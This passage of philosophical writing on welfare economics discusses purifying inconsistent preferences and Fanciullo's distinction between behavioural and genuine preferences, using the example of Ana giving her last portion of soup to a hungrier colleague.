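*The econ within or the econ above* defends purifying preferences without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. To purify preferences in the structural sense, we start with the preferences she has and ask how they would have to change to become consistent, without assuming that a consistent set is already hidden inside her.

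This answers the charge of bad psychology, but consistency alone rarely determines a single ordering, since Ana could repair a cycle of three preferences by reversing any one of them. An adviser might have to help her decide which. The ordering would then be a result of good advice, so the adviser couldn't have used it as the standard for that advice.

Even if Ana had only one purified ordering, it might not measure her welfare. Fanciullo points out that people can rationally prefer to suffer some harm in another person's place. Suppose one portion of soup is left and Ana, after careful thought, prefers that a hungrier colleague have it. Her preference needs no correction, but satisfying it leaves her without lunch. Fanciullo therefore separates behavioural preferences, which reflect everything that moves a person to act, from genuine preferences, which reflect only what she finds attractive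 or unattractive. He connects behavioural preferences with choice and genuine preferences with welfare. An economist who used the same ordering for both choice and welfare would correctly predict that Ana gives up the soup, but would wrongly record it as a gain for her.
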